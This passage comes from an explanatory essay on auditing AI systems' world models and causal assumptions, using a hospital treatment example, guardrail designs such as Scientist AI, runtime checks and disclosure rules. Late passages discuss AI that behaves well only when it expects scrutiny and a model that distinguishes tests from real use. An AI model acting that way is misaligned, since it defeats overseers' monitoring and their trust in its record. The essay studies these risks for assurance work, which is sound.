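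Engineers who certify safety-critical systems apply stricter standards. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) agree that a system needs an accurate model of its world, but hold that nobody can give strong assurance for a model built by machine learning. A self-driving car, for example, uses learned components to locate other vehicles. Engineers can build a trustworthy guard to check the car's planned manoeuvres, but if the guard relies on the same model of the road, it will approve a manoeuvre into a vehicle that the model omits.

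Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend guards with their own, much simpler models. Automatic emergency braking needs little more than a radar and the equations of a moving car, and engineers can assure it for a narrow task such as avoiding forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. The hospital could similarly add a fixed rule against exceeding a drug's maximum dose. Such a rule relies on few assumptions, but it doesn't check whether a permitted dose helps the patient.

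### Scientist AI

Guaranteed Safe AI does not specify where the world model comes from. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would form and weigh causal hypotheses itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented a version that would make predictions without pursuing goals and could screen the actions of other AI systems. It would block an action if the probability of violating the safety specification exceeded some threshold under any plausible reading of the specification.

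*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The training data would present most text as claims that somebody made. If a doctor wrote that a drug works, the system would treat the statement as observed and the drug's effectiveness as unknown. A component called the Explainer would propose unobserved facts that might account for the data, and the Predictor would give each a probability. In the hospital, the Explainer might suggest that doctors avoided treating frail patients, and an auditor could read this hypothesis and its probability.

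The probabilities should approximate a Bayesian posterior, which combines the weight a hypothesis had at the start with how well it predicts the data. For the hospital's models A and B, in which the treatment helps and does nothing, the rule is

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The two models give the hospital's records the same probability, so the last ratio is 1. If the system starts with 90% on A and 10% on B, it will still have 90% and 10% after a million records. Its estimate of the expected benefit of treatment will be 0.9 × 36 = 32.4 points. Reporting the 10% doubt is more honest than reporting model A alone, but that 10% comes entirely from the starting weights.

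Scientist AI would draw on more evidence than one hospital's records. Doctors' notes or trials of similar drugs might support one model over the other, and a system that had read all of them could notice something a single developer missed. But Bengio and colleagues state that their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

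A hidden common cause can lead the guardrail to pass a recommendation it should block. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 2% with the recommended treatment and 1% without it. The odds are 0.0204 and 0.0101, and the difference between their logarithms is 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the recommendation. If a hidden common cause made the risk with treatment look like 1.2%, the difference would be 0.18, and the recommendation would pass.

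The main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it had a hidden goal. The theorem puts an upper bound of C × R on the probability of this. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that score about equally well in training, before training favours any of them, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor needs many coordinated errors and training never rewards an answer for its real-world consequences. They have not measured either number for a working system.

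The theorem explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes due to insufficient data, so it would not cover harm from overlooking frailty. It also does not fully settle whether the system reports all the information it has. Friedl and colleagues extend their theorem on honest reporting to Scientist AI.

### The state of both projects in late 2026

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, has published a design and a safety argument but has not yet demonstrated a product. The design still lacks a finished method for turning ordinary text into claims and facts. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale.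 According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but has since moved away from that goal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI systems because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. The programme moved £18 million from that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

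Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. She plans to start with cybersecurity and hopes to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems before the programme ends in late 2027. Software is a promising start because it follows written instructions, so modelling it requires fewer guesses. An earlier American programme produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. For fields with uncertain causal structure, such as epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof of consistency would not show whether the hospital's treatment works.

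### Several models, conservative bounds and runtime checks

A system can allow for a wrong model by keeping several and acting only when all of them agree. Suppose the hospital's treatment has side effects that make it worthwhile only if it adds at least five points to the recovery rate. Model A predicts a gain of 36 points and model B predicts none, so the system would not recommend the treatment. This rule protects patients from the hidden trait in model B because somebody thought to include that model.

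Models that share an assumption can all be wrong together. If three models each independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. But if all three came from the same records and assumed there was no hidden common cause, a 5% chance of such a cause would mean at least a 5% chance that all three were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied components generally make a system more reliable, but say it is difficult to show how much they help in a particular case. Adding every model that fits the records would not solve the problem, because the effect could then be anywhere from −32 to 68 points and the system would never recommend treatment.

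Conservative bounds relax an assumption by a stated amount and require the specification to hold throughout the resulting range. With Duarte's method, a verifier could prove that the hospital's treatment helps on average as long as hidden confounding affects less than about 26% of patients. The proof would cover frailty, wealth and any other hidden cause within that limit, even if nobody had thought of it. It would not cover model B, which exceeds the limit, or a different kind of error, such as treated patients taking up nurses' time that others need.

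Runtime checks compare the world model's predictions with outcomes once the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues propose switching the system off, or handing control to a trustworthy backup, when there are signs that the world model is wrong. Suppose the hospital follows model A and treats everyone. Model A predicts that 68 of the next 100 patients will recover, while model B predicts 50. If the hospital switches to its backup when fewer than 60 recover, it has about a 97% chance of discovering the error if B is true, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm if A is true. In this case, using the system provides the experiment that the old records lacked, but if B is true, about 100 patients receive a useless treatment.

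The same check would detect nothing if the software recommended treatment only for patients doctors would have treated anyway, since both models predict the same recovery rate for them. It would also miss a false assumption that the treatment never harms anyone, because it measures only the average recovery rate.

| False assumption | Several models that must agree | Conservative bounds | Runtime checks |
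|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause of treatment and recovery | Catch it if one model includes a strong enough cause | Cover it up to the stated limit | Catch it if the system changes who gets treated |
| Future patients resemble past ones | Catch it if one model allows for the change | Cover changes within the stated range | Usually catch it if the change affects recorded data |
| The treatment harms nobody | Catch it if one model allows for harm | Cover it up to the stated share of patients | Miss it if the average result is as predicted |
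| No other route to harm exists | Miss a route that every model omits | Miss a route outside the model | Catch it only if someone measures the harm |

Runtime checks can also come too late. A hospital can stop using a drug after 100 disappointing results, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. If a side effect takes ten years to appear, patients may receive the drug for ten years before the checks detect it. Runtime checks are therefore more useful as a condition of approval when early failures are small, visible and reversible.

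The backup needs a world model too, even if only a simple one. A self-driving car cannot just switch off on a highway, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The hospital could return decisions to its doctors if they had kept up the skill of making them.

In the earlier example, the model had a 1% chance of being inadequate. Remedies that prevented harm in 90% of such cases would reduce the risk from an inadequate model to 0.1%, still a thousand times the risk that the verifier calculated. To make the two risks equal, the remedies would have to work in 99.99% of cases. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Engineers could run that many in simulation by planting errors in the world model, but they could only plant the kinds of error they had thought of.

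## Setting disclosure requirements and reaching a decision

No check catches every error in a world model, so an auditor has to approve or reject the hospital's system while some of its assumptions remain in doubt. Telling the developer in advance what to put in writing will give the auditor better grounds for the decision.

### What the developer should write down

Lin and Liu found no section on identification assumptions in any of the papers they surveyed. They propose a standard for research on neural networks that an auditor can adapt. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name their identification strategy, the argument that leads from the data to the causal conclusion. They would then number their assumptions, explain why each is plausible and what evidence supports it, and discuss how the conclusions change if the important ones fail.

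The proposal's summary calls for authors to stress at least one assumption, meaning to examine what happens to it under pressure. The detailed version requires them to provide, for every core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it. An auditor should use this stricter version, because a developer who has to stress only one assumption can choose the safest one.

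| Requirement | What the hospital's developer might write |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Causal: treating everyone instead of no one would raise the recovery rate by 36 points |
| Identification strategy | Comparison of treated and untreated patients with the same severity |
| Assumption and reasons | No unrecorded factor affects both treatment and recovery; doctors on two wards said they went by severity alone |
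| Stress | At the same severity and treatment, all doctors have equal recovery rates; the treatment still helps if hidden confounding affects less than 26% of patients |
| If the assumption fails | The benefit to patients whom doctors left untreated is unknown, so the system should leave those cases to doctors |

Lin and Liu exempt authors who describe their findings without causal language. An auditor should not offer developers this exemption. The hospital's developer could report only an association, that treated patients recover more often, but a system that recommends treatment relies on the claim that treatment causes recovery, however the developer describes it.

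Such statements could also become boilerplate. Lin and Liu answer this objection by asking reviewers to separate substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. One way to do this is to ask whether anybody could contradict the statement. "We assume no unmeasured confounding" would fit almost any study, but a doctor who remembers considering frailty can contradict the statement "doctors did not consider frailty".

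### Rules in medicine

Drug companies already work under similar rules. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines that drug regulators in many countries share. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a company should define exactly which effect a trial will estimate, state the key assumptions, and plan a sensitivity analysis in advance.

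One option is a tipping point analysis, which finds how badly an assumption must fail to change the interpretation of the result. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients a drug and 100 a placebo, and 20 in each group drop out before anyone records their outcomes. Of the 80 who remain in each group, 50 recover on the drug and 37 on the placebo. Even if none of the dropouts on the drug recovered, 13 of the 20 on the placebo would have to recover for the two groups to have equal recoveries. That is 65%, compared with 46% of the placebo patients who stayed. Doctors can judge whether the two groups of dropouts are likely to have differed that much.

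ICH also wants trial reports to state whether the company planned each analysis beforehand or added it later. The guideline's most useful rule for an AI auditor is that an analysis "might not be acceptable for decision making" if the company cannot thoroughly investigate what happens when its assumptions fail. A regulator can therefore reject a result without proving that an assumption it depends on is false.

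*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) sets out TARGET, a 21-item checklist for studies that use existing records to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers describe the trial they would have liked to run and explain how they reproduced each part from the records. They list the assumptions behind each effect they estimate and summarise the main ones in the abstract. They must also state when they began following each patient, a requirement that might have exposed the timing problem in the hormone therapy studies.

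According to the review *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials*, 94% of earlier studies of this type listed the variables they adjusted for, but only 37% listed potential confounders they had not measured. Journals can enforce a better standard. In *Raising the bar for causal inference*, Lumbard (2025) announced that *PLOS Medicine* now asks that such studies follow TARGET.

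A study can satisfy every TARGET item and still be wrong. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* cautions against using TARGET to judge a study's quality or risk of bias. Reviewers have other tools for that, such as ROBINS-I, which Jonathan Sterne and colleagues published in 2016. With it, they compare a study with an ideal trial, rate the risk of bias in seven areas, including confounding and missing data, and rate the whole study no better than its worst area. The hospital's auditor should apply the same rule, because excellent records of severity do not make up for missing records of frailty.

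### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires less. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the developer of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep the documentation up to date. The Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, including the key design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", signed test reports, foreseeable risks, and a plan for monitoring the system in use. The list does not mention sensitivity analysis, so the hospital's developer could state that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and recovery without calculating what would follow if one did. The documentation is also meant for authorities and certification bodies, so the ward doctors who could correct it may never see it.

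The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left this list unchanged but postponed the obligation to 2 December 2027 for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, the Commission will issue guidance on monitoring plans, instead of a binding template, by September 2027.

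A hospital can require a numbered list of assumptions and a sensitivity analysis as conditions of purchase, even if the law does not yet require them.

### Who chose the assumptions, and why

A developer can meet all these requirements and still choose assumptions that favour its product. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposes "sensitivity auditing", which examines the people and purposes behind a model's numbers as well as the numbers themselves. The auditor looks for unstated assumptions, asks whether they reflect someone's values or interests, and invites people outside the profession to question them.

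In one of their examples, researchers had found more childhood leukaemia near power lines, and a Dutch ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases the country's lines would cause if the link were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with a national total of about 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the institute had not stated. At a workshop that included the institute's experts, participants ranked the assumptions by their influence on the answer. The researchers also rated each assumption's "pedigree", meaning the quality of the evidence and methods behind it.

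The most influential assumptions had the weakest basis. The most troublesome ones were in figures the institute had borrowed from other fields, so a review of its own calculations would have missed them. The hospital's auditor should likewise trace any number the developer took from elsewhere, such as a side-effect rate from a trial in younger patients.

People also choose the range over which they vary an assumption. In the safety model for a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, analysts assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found traces from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the planned store, which suggested a rate of about three metres a year. A sensitivity analysis within the original range would have missed this possibility, however carefully it was done. An auditor should therefore ask who set the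 limits and what evidence they used.

People can demand scrutiny to serve their own interests. Saltelli and colleagues mention the tobacco companies, which exaggerated uncertainty about the harm from smoking, and critics who saw proposed American rules on risk assessment as a way to bog regulators down "in the name of transparency". A competitor of the hospital's developer could keep raising doubts about assumptions indefinitely. Saltelli and colleagues would give most scrutiny to assumptions that have a weak pedigree and a strong influence on the result. This also gives the auditor a reason to stop pursuing assumptions that could not change the decision.

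### From assumptions to actions

The next table lists a suggested action for each assumption, based on how well the auditor could check it and how much the conclusion depends on it. "Bounded" means a sensitivity analysis has shown how large a violation would have to be to change the decision.

| Evidence on the assumption | Dependence | Action | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | Approve, and have the developer drop the assumption | The treatment harms nobody, if only the average effect matters |
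| Tested, by a method likely to catch a serious violation | Strong | Approve | The software uses the disclosed model |
| Bounded, and no plausible violation changes the decision | Strong | Approve with monitoring | No hidden common cause, if doctors' files suggest that it affects far fewer than 26% of patients |
| Bounded, but a plausible violation changes the decision | Strong | Require an experiment | No hidden common cause, if doctors often chose patients by frailty |
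| Neither, but early failures are visible and reversible | Moderate | Approve with monitoring | Future patients resemble past ones |
| Neither, but an experiment is feasible | Strong | Require an experiment | Treating one patient takes no care away from others |
| Neither, and no experiment can give an answer in time | Strong | Refuse | No serious side effect appears after ten years |

The strictest action in any row applies to the whole system. If an assumption fails its test, the developer has to correct the model before the auditor decides anything.

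Assumptions that seem safe one by one may not be safe together. Suppose the treatment must raise recovery by at least five points to justify its side effects. A plausible amount of frailty could reduce the 36-point benefit by 20 points, and a plausible change in the kinds of patients could reduce it by 15. Either problem alone would leave a worthwhile benefit of 16 or 21 points, but both together would leave only one point. Saltelli and colleagues therefore recommend varying all the doubtful assumptions at once. ICH prefers to start with one at a time, because reviewers can then see which assumption caused a change. The auditor needs the separate results to decide what to investigate and the combined result to decide whether to approve.

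### Whether to pay for an experiment

The table does not specify how probable a failure must be before the auditor refuses. Suppose that approval gains 1 if the system's main assumption holds and loses 10 if it fails, while refusal gains and loses nothing. If the chance of failure is p, the average value of approval is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

The value of approval is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. At 5%, it is 0.45, so an auditor who had to decide immediately should approve.

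An experiment that settled the question could still be worthwhile. There is a 95% chance that it would confirm the assumption, and the auditor would then approve the system and gain 1. Otherwise, the auditor would refuse and lose nothing. The average result is 0.95, compared with 0.45 for approving at once, so the experiment is worth up to 0.5.

| Chance that the assumption fails | Value of approving now | Best choice without an experiment | Most that a decisive experiment is worth |
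|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | Approve | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.45 | Approve | 0.50 |
| 9.1% | 0 | Either | 0.91 |
| 20% | −1.20 | Refuse | 0.80 |
| 50% | −4.50 | Refuse | 0.50 |

An experiment is worth most when the arguments for approval and refusal are evenly balanced. If experts' estimates of p range from 2% to 20%, some will want to approve the system and others to refuse it. But a decisive experiment is worth at least 0.2 anywhere in that range, so they should all support one that costs less than 0.2.

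Real experiments can give wrong answers and take time, both of which reduce their value. With p at 5%, an experiment that detects a false assumption 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 5% of the time is worth about 0.35. If the benefits of approval would build up evenly over four years, a decisive experiment that took one year would be worth about 0.26 instead of 0.5. If it took more than about two years, immediate approval would be better.

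Monitoring can change the answer more than either of these. Suppose the hospital could notice a failure early and stop using the system, reducing the loss from 10 to 1. Approval at a 5% risk would then be worth 0.90, and an experiment could add at most 0.05. The auditor could approve at any risk below 50%. But if nobody can notice or reverse the harm, the loss is still 10 and the risk limit is still 1/11.

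That limit applies to the chance that at least one essential assumption fails. If five independent assumptions each have a 3% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 14%, which is too high. The limit also depends on the figure of 10, which is a judgement about how bad the harm would be. If the loss were 30, the limit would be 1/31, or about 3%, and the auditor should refuse at 5%. The developer should not choose this figure, because it profits from approval while patients bear the harm.

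### Whether monitoring can replace understanding

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that approval of an AI system should rest on safeguards such as monitoring. They consider it useful to understand how a system works internally, but call it a fallacy to make that understanding the decisive condition for using the system. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability, and the power to withdraw a licence.

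Konrad and colleagues would approve a system only for a specific use. They also require independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and stated conditions for withdrawing approval. A deployment scores 1 or 0 on each of these six requirements, and its lowest score determines whether it is approved, so one that meets five is not approved even though its average is 0.83.

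The evidence for approving individual uses of an AI system instead of the whole system is persuasive. In a field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. A hospital system that gives good advice about pneumonia could similarly give bad advice about heart failure.

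Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal activity and how well the model's output reflected them. They conclude that understanding a system does not guarantee control over it. This is a good point about repairing systems, but auditors do not have to repair them. An auditor who learned that the software had registered a dangerous drug interaction, but that its advice did not account for it, would have a strong reason to refuse approval.

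In a 2024 review, only 62 of 692 American documents on approved AI medical devices (9.0%) contained a prospective study of the device after its release. Konrad and colleagues present this as a gap that their proposed standard would expose. But it also suggests that the monitoring they would rely on as a safeguard is often missing, although a manufacturer may monitor a device in ways that the document does not mention.

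The strongest reply to Konrad and colleagues starts from their own concession that examining a system's internals is plausibly the most direct way to discover that it is pursuing a deceptive goal, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. A system that behaved well only while it expected scrutiny would have an excellent record until it caused harm, and withdrawing approval afterwards could be too late. They also cite a 2025 study in which a language model could often tell tests from real use, though less well than people could. The exception they concede may therefore matter more than their general rule when a highly capable system could cause irreversible harm.

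Monitoring can also fail without deception, for instance if the hospital's software recommends treatment only for patients whom doctors would have treated anyway. The comparison with surgeons is also limited, because a surgeon's mistaken belief affects only that surgeon's patients, while the software's errors reach every hospital that uses it.

These replies do not mean that someone must explain a system's entire internal mechanism before anyone may use it. Konrad and colleagues make a good case against that requirement, at least for narrow uses with visible and reversible failures. But the hospital's causal graph describes patients, not the software's internals, so their argument gives the developer no reason to withhold it. An auditor needs the graph's assumptions to decide which patients an approval should cover and which results should end it. The hospital's approval could cover only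 patients like those in the records, name the doctor responsible, and expire after a year, or sooner if far fewer patients recovered than the graph predicted.
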